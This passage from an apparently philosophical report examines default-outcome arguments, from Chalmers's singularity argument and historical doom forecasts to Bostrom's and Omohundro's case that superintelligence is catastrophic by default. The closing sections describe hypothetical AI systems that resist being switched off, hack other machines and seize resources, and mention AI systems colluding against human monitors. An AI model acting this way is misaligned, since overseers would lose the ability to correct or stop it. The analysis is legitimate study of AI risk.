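Chalmers's defeaters are preventers in the terminology of this report. As the nuclear war shows, a preventer can be a catastrophe itself.

Some obstacles to superintelligence are not defeaters, even in Chalmers's sense. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent. If the gains kept halving, machines would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point. No one would ever have the capacity to build a superintelligence, so no defeater would have stopped them from using it, and the third premise would be false. Thorstad (2022) attacks the argument at this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, claiming that it rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, Chalmers cannot save the argument by appealing to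 defeaters. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses such criticisms and concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that AI could still improve itself quickly enough to matter for safety.

### Price will rise unless it doesn't

Chalmers points out that his conclusion would have been nearly trivial if he had defined a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence. He would have been claiming only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, and no course of events could count against that.

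Philosophers of science know the problem from laws that hold only *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). Economists claim that if demand for a product rises while supply stays constant, its price will rise. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, point out that this is false as it stands, since a natural disaster may disrupt the market or sellers may not know that demand has risen. Nobody could list all the exceptions, but adding "so long as nothing interferes" may reduce the claim to "the price will rise unless it doesn't", which is trivially true.

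The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) borrows an illustration from the philosopher Marc Lange. Someone says she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she mentions a new exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". Her listeners soon realise she has not committed herself to anything.

A general clause can avoid this without listing every exception. An astronomer who calculates a planet's orbit from gravity alone has to assume that magnetism, friction and, as Carl Hempel added, angels are not pushing it off course. Earman and Roberts explain that Hempel excludes them all at once by requiring the total force on the planet to equal the gravitational force. This rules out indefinitely many kinds of interference, but because the condition is only about forces, we can understand it without knowing where the planet will end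 up.

An "unless" in a default-outcome argument should meet the same standard. We must be able to specify what would prevent the outcome, and to check whether it was present, without relying on the fact that the outcome didn't occur. The philosophers Pietroski and Rey ask for something similar from *ceteris paribus* laws. They compare invoking the clause to writing a cheque, which is good only if the writer can explain each exception by a factor for which there is independent evidence.

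Passing this test does not make a claim true or even sensible. Earman and Roberts give the example of a supposed law that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, we can explain the failure by its molecular structure, for which we have plenty of independent evidence. The law is still silly, because being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. A default-outcome argument therefore also needs evidence of a process that would lead to the outcome unless preventers interrupted it. In Chalmers's argument, that process is machines designing better machines.

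His situational defeaters pass the test easily. Historians could establish that a nuclear war had taken place without knowing whether a superintelligence existed. Lack of motivation is harder to establish. If three peaceful and prosperous centuries went by without a superintelligence, a defender of the argument might say that people can't have wanted one enough. If her only evidence was that nobody had built one, she would be making excuses like the runner. She would need other evidence, such as laws, budgets or votes. If companies had spent heavily on the attempt throughout, she could hardly blame a lack of interest.

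Chalmers admits that the line is blurry between circumstances that stop people from using a capacity and circumstances that mean they never had it. A shortage of resources could fall on either side. He says this matters little for his purposes, but it matters to anyone testing the argument. If every project ran out of electricity, we could call that a defeater and keep the premises, or conclude that people never had the capacity and reject a premise. A defender of the argument should say in advance which she would do.

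### From the conditional to a forecast

Even when the preventers are well specified, the conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz objects that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which Chalmers's argument does not establish.

Prinz thinks that a defeater is likely. He suggests that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably already arisen and created many simulated worlds, and that we are probably in one of them. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them. He also thinks that we may destroy ourselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons.

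In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers the exotic argument by suggesting that superintelligent beings would run most of their simulations unobserved, where they would pose little danger to their creators. About the ordinary disasters he says "perhaps so, perhaps not". He says he is happy with the limited conclusion that, absent defeaters, there will be a singularity, his word for the intelligence explosion.

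The reply is fair, because the possibility of a pandemic is no reason to doubt that machines could design better machines. But it means Chalmers can't claim to have shown that superintelligence is probable. His argument doesn't need that claim, since he mainly wants people to take the possibility seriously. He thinks that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. If superintelligence were 90 per cent likely in that time provided nothing prevented it, then a chance of just over 1 per cent that nothing would prevent it would be enough to reach that threshold.

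To work out how likely superintelligence is within some period, a person also has to estimate how likely the preventers are, and then combine the probabilities as for the boulder and the lever. To take some invented figures, say that superintelligence is 90 per cent likely if nothing prevents it and 5 per cent likely if something does, and that the chance of prevention is 60 per cent. The 5 per cent is there because people may evade a ban, or recover from a war. The probability of superintelligence is then

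$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.39$$

A person with these credences accepts the conditional claim with some confidence, but should still bet against superintelligence at even odds. The forecast is also more sensitive to the chance of prevention than to the strength of the argument. Making the argument watertight, so that 90 per cent became 100, would raise the forecast only from 39 to 43 per cent. If the chance of prevention were 20 per cent instead of 60, the forecast would be 73 per cent. (The 90 per cent has to allow for the possibility that the argument is unsound.)

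Chalmers points out that defeaters could arise at any of three stages: before human-level AI, from there to AI more intelligent than any human, or from there to superintelligence. If the stages were independent, a 60 per cent chance of prevention would require only a 26 per cent chance of a defeater at each, since $0.74^3$ is about 0.4. The stages are unlikely to be independent, because a government willing to ban one kind of research may well ban the next.

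The period a forecast covers also matters. A ten-year moratorium might prevent superintelligence from arriving by a given date, but it would hardly affect a forecast that covers several centuries. Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. Over periods that long, estimating the chance of prevention mostly means judging how stable laws and governments are, and knowing how AI works helps little with that.

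### Warnings that change the odds

People who hear a forecast may act on it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) examines how a theory's predictions can change people's beliefs, and thereby the behaviour the theory is about. A warning is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it predicts, which is usually the purpose of giving one. The warnings about the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug may be examples.

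Suppose that publishing the forecast in the example raises the chance of prevention from 60 to 90 per cent. The probability of superintelligence then falls from 39 to 13.5 per cent, so the published figure is now wrong, although it was right when the forecaster calculated it. The chance of superintelligence if nothing prevents it is still 90 per cent.

A forecaster can try to allow for her own influence. Imagine that the chance of prevention depends on the figure $p$ that she publishes, and equals $0.3 + 0.6p$. If she announces that superintelligence is impossible, few people bother to prevent it, and its real probability is 64.5 per cent. If she announces 90 per cent, the alarm brings it down to 18.6 per cent. To publish a figure that will still be right once people have read it, she has to solve

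$$p = 0.9\,(0.7 - 0.6p) + 0.05\,(0.3 + 0.6p)$$

which gives about 43 per cent. In practice nobody knows how strongly people will react. It is easier to publish the conditional probability and the chance of prevention separately, so that readers can revise the second when they see what others are doing.

Warnings can also backfire. Chalmers discussed his argument with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, and asked whether the American government might prevent such AI from being built because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. If governments generally reason like this, a warning that superintelligence is coming could make them less likely to prevent it and bring it sooner.

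### When the forecast fails

If governments ban the research and superintelligence never appears, anyone who flatly predicted it was wrong. Someone who claimed only that it would arrive absent defeaters has not been refuted, because the ban is a defeater. But her claim has not been confirmed either, because superintelligence might never have arrived even without the ban.

Her claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it has to be about what would have happened without the ban, and the ban's existence cannot show that. If the claim meant only "either something prevents superintelligence or it arrives", the ban would make it true. But a ban on alchemy would equally make it true that alchemists will turn lead into gold by 2100 unless the government intervenes.

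If superintelligence does not appear, how much that counts against the conditional depends on whether something prevented it. Suppose an advocate holds the credences above, and a sceptic thinks superintelligence is only 10 per cent likely if nothing prevents it and 1 per cent likely if something does. If none appears after a ban, the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 99 per cent and the advocate 95 per cent, so it barely favours the sceptic. If none appears although nothing prevented it, the sceptic gave that outcome 90 per cent and the advocate 10 per cent, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of nine.

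The best test would be a randomised experiment. Researchers can test many *ceteris paribus* claims by assigning cases at random to two groups and changing one factor in one group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they don't need to know what else affects the result, because chance distributes the other causes roughly evenly. Nobody can randomly assign a preventer to half of a large number of civilisations, so the evidence about superintelligence has to be less direct.

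Some evidence can come from earlier steps. Before any ban, researchers can measure whether more capable systems are better at designing their successors, and whether the gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next. Steadily shrinking gains would count against the proportionality thesis, even if a later ban prevented anyone from observing the final step. Steady or growing gains would support it, though they could still stop at a level nobody had reached. If only some countries adopted a ban, or if a ban lapsed, researchers could also check whether progress continued where it was allowed. Stagnation there, despite ample money and effort, would suggest that the ban was not what had held superintelligence back.

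## Earlier forecasts of catastrophe by default

Some well-known forecasts of disaster are now old enough to check. When a predicted disaster has not happened, the forecaster may have been wrong about the mechanism, something may have prevented the disaster, or it may still happen. Each explanation justifies a different attitude to the next forecast.

### Population and food

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that a population doubles every 25 years when nothing checks it, as it had in the United States. He thought farmers could at best add a fixed amount to the food supply in each 25-year period. Population would then grow as 1, 2, 4, 8 and food as 1, 2, 3, 4. After 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and ten times as much food.

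Malthus argued that something would always hold population down to the level of the food supply, so he didn't expect the 512-fold growth that unchecked doubling would produce. The check might be famine, disease, or people putting off marriage, which he thought led to vice. He gave no date for a disaster because he believed the pressure was already at work and always would be.

Malthus's 225 years ended in 2023. He put Britain's population at 7 million, so repeated doubling would have taken it to 3.6 billion, while the most food he thought possible would have fed 70 million. The actual population was about 66 million, close to that limit, but hunger was not the reason. The British import much of their food, eat far better than they did in 1798 and choose to have small families, largely thanks to contraception, which Malthus considered a vice.

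Farmers have also increased food production faster than Malthus thought possible. If we start from a world population of a billion, as he did for illustration, then under his limit they could feed another billion people every 25 years, or 2.4 billion more between 1961 and 2021. The population grew by nearly 5 billion in that time, and the average person had more to eat by the end. So Malthus was wrong about food, and he also underrated a preventer.

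His arithmetic does show that no population can keep doubling forever, and the American biologist Paul Ehrlich began from the same point. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) calculated that if humanity kept doubling every 37 years, then in 900 years there would be about 100 people for each square yard of the planet, oceans included. He called the assumption absurd and concluded that growth must stop sooner or later. That conclusion is sound, but growth can stop because births fall or because deaths rise, and the calculation doesn't show which will happen.

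Ehrlich expected deaths to rise soon. The populations of poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years, so these countries would have to double their food, power, roads and doctors in the same time just to maintain their living standards. He made the unconditional prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The book also makes a longer-range, default-outcome argument that humanity will breed itself into oblivion unless it brings the birth rate into balance with the death rate.

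In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s", but kept his prediction that the next nine years would probably tell the story. He had also written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but the rate fell in both decades. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh in 1974 and Ethiopia in the mid-1980s, but famine deaths came nowhere near hundreds of millions. Farmers in Asia and Latin America had adopted new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Women in poor countries also began to have fewer children, a change Ehrlich saw "no sign" of in 1971. Women in Brazil, Turkey and Costa Rica, which were all on his list of countries with fast-doubling populations, now have fewer than two children on average.

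The new wheat doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed prediction, because he had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines. Someone could still defend the weaker claim that huge famines would have come without the wheat, but that is hard to test. Forty years later, Ehrlich and his wife Anne maintained that the book was still useful "despite its flaws", in a passage reproduced by the Environment & Society Portal.

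The mistake may have done harm. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* blames his book, in its heading, for a wave of repression around the world. This may exaggerate the book's influence, but India's government did sterilise millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under duress.

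### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to examine a similar worry. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and academics. The model, World3, calculates how population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another from 1900 to 2100.

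The best-known result is the "standard run", which assumes no major change in the physical, economic and social relationships that had governed growth until then. Industry expands until the remaining resources become expensive to extract. Extraction then absorbs the capital that would have replaced worn-out factories, so industrial output falls, along with food production and health care, and finally the population falls too. Industrial output per head starts to fall around 2015 and population around 2030, although Meadows and her colleagues warned readers not to take the exact dates seriously. When they doubled the initial stock of resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

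The standard run is an explicit claim about what happens if nobody changes course, so its critics disputed how the model produced a collapse. A group at the University of Sussex found in 1973 that the collapse was postponed indefinitely if they assumed that technologies for finding resources, recycling them and controlling pollution improved by one or two per cent a year. Economists complained that the model had no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, look for more and find substitutes.

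Researchers have since compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner, at Australia's national science agency, reported in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run well but were a much poorer fit for the scenarios in which technology or deliberate restraint prevents collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and a later version of the model. The closest fits were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and a run in which very rapid technical progress avoids collapse. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues then adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better, and the model still produced a collapse, with somewhat later peaks.

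These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. A curve that will collapse can look just like one that will level off while both are still rising, so decades of good fit do little to show which one we are on. Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Nobody knows how much of every resource is left, and "pollution" is not a single quantity, so Turner used atmospheric carbon dioxide as a proxy. Industrial output has kept growing since 2015, which counts against the original standard run but not against the version with doubled resources, where the decline comes later. We still don't know whether growth without a change of course ends in collapse.

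### Nuclear war

In 1960 the English novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, told American scientists that governments had two choices. They could restrict nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them, which would carry some risk. Or they could refuse, in which case the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. Snow said in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that China and several other states would then have bombs within six years, and that some of those bombs would go off within ten. He called this "a certainty of disaster".

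His argument was statistical. Plutonium is relatively easy to make, so a dozen or more states could build nuclear weapons, and if enough states had enough of them, some would explode through accident, folly or madness.

China tested a bomb in 1964, as Snow expected, but few other states followed. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to test only underground. But the arms race continued, and the world had more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the bombs' conventional explosives scattered plutonium. No nuclear weapon has exploded outside of a test since 1945.

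A defender of Snow could say that the 1963 treaty was a preventer, since he had asked for an agreement on tests as a first step. But he had described it as a mere token, and most of what he feared from the arms race happened anyway. It's more natural to say that he got the odds wrong. If the chance of an explosion is $p$ each year, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To make an explosion 99 per cent likely within ten years, $p$ would have to be about 37 per cent. If $p$ were 1 per cent, the chance over ten years would be only about 10 per cent, and the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without an explosion would be slightly better than even. The decades without an explosion therefore refute Snow's date, but they are compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable. His "statistical truth" also does not guarantee an explosion eventually, because governments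 might reduce $p$ quickly enough to avoid one.

Time's *A State of Siege* (1968) reported a lecture in which Snow suggested that events might prove Malthus right within a generation. In the 1960 speech, which has held up better on food, he had said that science already knew enough to feed the hungry half of the world and that only the will was missing.

### Ozone and the millennium bug

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, threatened the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule without being used up, so it can destroy thousands more. They expected the damage to build up over decades if people kept releasing the gases. In 1985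 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had forecast. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later and then tightened it until it phased out CFCs.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without the treaty. They assumed that unregulated production of ozone-depleting gases would grow by 3 per cent a year, and ran their model to 2065. In the model, chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, so losing ozone cools the stratosphere and alters its circulation, which in turn affects the ozone.

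By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 per cent. Severe depletion at the poles lasted all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 summer levels of skin-burning radiation had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

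The forecast of ozone loss is the clearest case of a sound claim about a default outcome that people then prevented. Newman and colleagues point out that laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere had firmly established the link between CFCs and ozone loss, so the claim doesn't rest on the simulation alone. The figures for 2065 are less secure. Growth of 3 per cent a year would have raised CFC production tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and people with burnt skin would surely have cut back before then, even without a treaty. The simulation shows what would have happened if nobody had ever intervened, which is different from what would probably have happened if countries had failed to agree in Montreal.

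The success surprised even some experts. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, as saying that he hadn't thought the protocol would work as well as it did. A well-informed person in 1987 could therefore reasonably have put the probability of serious ozone loss much higher than it looks in hindsight.

The Y2K fault, or millennium bug, arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. Unless someone repaired them, many programs would read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000 and miscalculate ages, interest and expiry dates. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. One exception was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

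Engineers could show that the Year 2000 bug was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. The dispute is about how much damage the bug would have done without repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little on repairs and had not much more trouble than the United States, which suggests that the alarm was excessive. But these countries also relied less on computers, and they could use software that others had already repaired.

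| Forecast | Condition | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus: population presses against food | Population grows unless something checks it | None | Wrong about food; people also chose smaller families |
| Snow: nuclear bombs go off | No test agreement, and the arms race spreads | About 1970 | Date wrong; danger still open |
| Ehrlich: hundreds of millions starve | None | 1970s, later also 1980s | Wrong |
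| *The Limits to Growth*: industry and population collapse | No major change of course | Early to mid 21st century | Open |
| Ozone layer: severe depletion | Growing use of CFCs | Over several decades | Mechanism right; a treaty prevented the outcome |
| Y2K: computers fail | Nobody repairs the software | 1 January 2000 | Mechanism right; repairs worked, but the scale is disputed |

### From failed forecasts to distrust

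People who doubt a new warning often point to old ones. Their argument runs:

1. People have often argued that a disaster would happen unless something prevented it.
2. When the time came, the disaster almost never happened.
3. The new warning is of the same kind.
4. So the new warning is probably wrong too.

The failure of earlier forecasts of catastrophe gives us more reason to doubt the arguments for a new forecast than to believe the forecast is false. Paul Ehrlich's failed 1968 forecast of mass famine is evidence that intelligent people can find a bad argument for doom compelling, but it isn't evidence that some new technology is safe. Anyone who suspects they would have believed Ehrlich in 1968 has some reason to trust their own conviction less.

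Six cases are too few to estimate how often such forecasts come true, and they are a biased sample because they are famous. The Conversation's *A long fuse* says Ehrlich's book sold more than 2 million copies, so many people remember how wrong it was. A New Orleans newspaper warned in 2002 that a hurricane could flood the city, and Hurricane Katrina flooded most of it three years later, but fewer people remember that warning.

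Even with a fair sample, someone has to decide which warnings are "of the same kind". This is the reference-class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of disaster differs between them. We could group warnings about superintelligence with prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed so far. We could also group superintelligence itself with powerful newcomers, a class in which the weaker side does very badly. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, makes this comparison, citing the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, the British colonisation of Australia, and the rats and brown tree snakes that wiped out native animals on islands.

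However, the essay only collects precedents in which a similar pattern has already caused serious harm, which excludes harmless cases. Under ecologists' rough and much-disputed "tens rule", about one in ten species introduced into the wild establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. If so, the reference class should also include the 99 in every hundred introductions that don't produce a pest. A defender could reply that most of those species were weak competitors, which a superintelligence by definition would not be. That's fair, but the defender then needs a separate argument that a superintelligence would compete with us at all, because a list of conquests doesn't show that it would.

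The sceptic can answer that some reference classes are still better than others. A good one groups cases by features that bear on the mechanism, and whoever chooses it does so before looking at how the cases turned out. The warnings about famine and ozone came six years apart, both from scientists worried about the environment. But Ehrlich extrapolated human behaviour, while Molina and Rowland relied on chemistry that laboratories could check. That difference seems a better guide to which warning deserved belief than their shared subject, though with so few cases this may be hindsight. Whatever the reference class, a new forecaster can check for two earlier mistakes. Malthus and Ehrlich underrated how far people would change their behaviour, and Snow and Ehrlich set their dates much too early.

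### Prevented disasters in the count

A simple count of disasters that never happened puts the ozone layer next to Ehrlich's famines. It treats every self-defeating warning as an error.

Imagine that twenty forecasts of disaster have come due and none of the disasters has happened. In eight cases, someone intervened. Independent evidence shows that five of those eight disasters would otherwise have occurred, and nobody can tell about the other three. Nobody intervened in the remaining twelve cases. As unconditional predictions, all 20 forecasts were wrong. As claims about what would happen if nobody intervened, 5 of the 17 we can judge were right, or 29 per cent. Someone deciding whether to try to prevent a disaster needs the second figure.

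Sceptics can fairly insist that forecasters show, case by case, that a predicted catastrophe was averted because people acted on the warning. Chemistry and measurements support this claim for ozone depletion. The claim is only partly justified for Y2K, and it isn't justified for Ehrlich's prediction. Sceptics can also argue that successful prevention is a reason for optimism, because it shows that people do respond to warnings.

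How far that optimism applies to other dangers depends on what made it possible to prevent this one. Scientists could measure the Antarctic ozone hole while there was still time to act. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. Governments could start with a weak treaty and strengthen it as the evidence came in. A danger would be much harder to prevent if it gave no early sign, or if whoever held back first would lose out.

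### Disasters that nobody survives to record

No historian will ever record the extinction of humanity. Even if extinction had been likely in every past century, anyone who looked back would find an unbroken run of survival. Let $S$ be the fact that humanity has survived so far, $O$ the fact that there are people now to notice it, and $r$ the risk per century. Then

$$P(S \mid O, r) = 1$$

for every $r$ below 1. If we take $O$ for granted, survival is equally probable whether the risk was high or low, so it can't be evidence for either. This is an observer selection effect. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that such effects cast an "anthropic shadow" over the record, hiding the kinds of catastrophe that would have left no observers.

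Whether we should take $O$ for granted is controversial. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk was low. The doomsday argument, which draws conclusions about the future from our place among all the humans who will ever live, raises similar questions.

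A less controversial answer is to look at disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a hazard strikes on average once a century, and one strike in ten kills everybody. People who have survived for a thousand years should expect to find about nine lesser disasters in their history. If strikes are independent, the chance that they find none is $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,000. A history free of lesser disasters is therefore strong evidence against such a hazard, even though only survivors can observe it. Similarly, geologists can count the craters of smaller asteroids, and palaeontologists can date the extinctions of other species.

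Selection effects cannot explain why Ehrlich's and Snow's forecasts failed, because many people would have survived a famine that killed hundreds of millions, or the accidental explosion of one bomb, and would have written about it.

Smaller disasters are informative about a fatal one only if the same process produces both. Small and large asteroids orbit the sun together, so we can learn something about large impacts from small craters. The physicists who checked in 1945 whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere had to rely on calculation, because no smaller fires would have come before such an ignition.

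## The argument that superintelligence is catastrophic by default

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone who argues that one would be catastrophic has to reason from an account of how it would work, as the physicists did in 1945. The best-known argument of this kind takes up little more than a page of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?"

Bostrom begins by arguing that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. It could then become what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole planet. The future would depend on its goals.

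The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing disease, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would be kind or wise.

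The instrumental convergence thesis then explains why a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. Some means are useful for almost any end. A system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it continues to exist, if nobody changes its goal, if it becomes more intelligent, and if it acquires better technology and more matter and energy. People might try to stop it, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct soon.

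Bostrom thinks such a system would keep acquiring resources even after it had enough, because it could always use the surplus to become a little more secure or slightly improve its plan. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build computers and fortifications. Once it could make a self-copying space probe, launching one would bring in more and more material without further input from the system. He grants that these reasons are weaker for a system that lacks the technology to use extra resources efficiently, or that faces rivals of similar power. The claim about resources therefore depends partly on the claim about a decisive advantage.

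### From "could" to "probably will"

Bostrom's wording is more cautious than his chapter title. His steps make claims of different strengths, and none of them amounts to a forecast.

| Step | Bostrom's claim | Kind of claim | What a forecast of probable catastrophe would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive capability | The first superintelligence "might well" gain a decisive advantage | Possibility, and a serious one | That it, or several systems together, probably would |
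| Orthogonality | Almost any goal can in principle go with high intelligence | Possibility | An account of which goals are likely |
| Ease of simple goals | A trivial goal is easier to build in than a humane one, so without special effort the system may have one | Tendency | That developers' methods will probably produce a harmful goal |
| Instrumental convergence | A wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations, give reasons to gain resources and survive | Tendency | That the system's actual goal is in this range and nothing outweighs those reasons |
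| Conclusion | Existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" | Possibility, if nobody makes a special effort | All of the above, and that special efforts will probably fail |

People often infer too much from the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) notes that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that it doesn't imply an arbitrary goal would be easy to install. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, distinguishes two readings of it. The first is that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. The second is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Only the second is about probability, and it doesn't follow from the first, because many motivations can be possible without being equally likely.

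Bostrom's reason to expect bad goals is that they are easier to program than good ones. Someone can easily write a program that counts the digits of pi a computer has stored, but nobody knows how to write one that measures human flourishing, so a programmer in a hurry would choose the digits. This was a sensible worry about programmers who write a goal into the code by hand. Developers now train their systems on huge amounts of human writing and then on judgements of the systems' answers, so the difficulty of writing a goal in code is a poor guide to the goals those systems will end up with. The argument needs a premise about the goals that training produces.

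In his map of Bostrom's book, Betz arranges the main premises in the same way but states them more strongly. He has all superintelligent systems likely to want as many physical resources as possible, whatever their final goals, and a takeover is likely rather than something that could easily happen. In a summary published by Quillette (2024), doom is "very likely" by default. The summary also explains "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them, but orthogonal does not mean opposed, and Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent. If the thesis were that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours, it would assume most of what he has to prove.

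### Omohundro's drives

The idea that dangerous behaviour will appear unless someone prevents it is older than Bostrom's book. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom quoted this definition in 2012 and called Omohundro's work on the subject pioneering.

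In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot that wants to win at chess. The robot can't win games if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. More computing power would help it play better, so it will break into other machines. It will also improve its own software, but carefully, because if a mistake changed its goal, it would no longer be trying to win at chess.

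Omohundro also argued that such systems would become steadily more rational. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and a clever opponent could charge it for every leg of the journey. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids such exploitation only if it behaves as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. A system that can rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to remove its inconsistencies. Bostrom is less sure about this step. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit it may lose little by staying inconsistent, and could save the effort of fixing this.

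The claim that a machine will have these drives unless its designers counteract them is informative only if we can tell whether they have done so without waiting to see whether the machine misbehaves. Omohundro doubts that barriers around the software would work, because an intelligent machine would treat them as problems to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a second machine to do what it would not do itself. That leaves the choice of goals as the main way to counteract the drives.

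Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, since it saves them trouble with almost everything else they want to do, but nobody has a drive to file one. Likewise, the chess robot resists the off switch only because staying on helps it win. Its reason to resist can therefore be overridden, and Omohundro mentions cases in which a similar reason fails. For example, a system normally has reason to keep its goals as they are, but it might deliberately acquire a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals to deter them.

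### Could it overpower everyone?

A system with bad goals that wants resources causes a catastrophe only if it can take them. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) points out that intelligence is not the same as power. A superintelligence might be slow to develop new weapons, because experiments take time. Companies could guard their systems better, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes and look for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence arrives, there may also be billions of other capable AI systems with an interest in stopping any one of them from taking over.

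Defenders of the argument reply that humanity would not know how to keep those other systems on its side, and that the systems might cooperate against us. This reply relies on the premise about goals, because if developers could make most AI systems trustworthy, the trustworthy ones could help contain the rest. The steps about capability and goals are therefore not independent, and a reason for optimism about either would also be a reason for optimism about the other.

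Kraus's objection most weakens the version of the argument in which a single system outwits everyone, but machines could also gain power without winning a sudden contest. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) mention that software is easy to copy, so a large population of AI systems could become powerful through numbers alone. People might also hand over control voluntarily, as an army does when it lets software direct its drones.

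### Would a superintelligence think better of it?

Many people's first reaction to the pi-calculating machine is that nothing so intelligent could be so stupid. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this reaction into a logical objection. They reduce the argument to two premises:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
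2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* argues that the premise about control needs general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities, while the premise about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one has. If so, the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and the argument is invalid. The paper adds that a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals. If it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent at Go, the paper asks, why couldn't it also work out that killing everyone would be bad?

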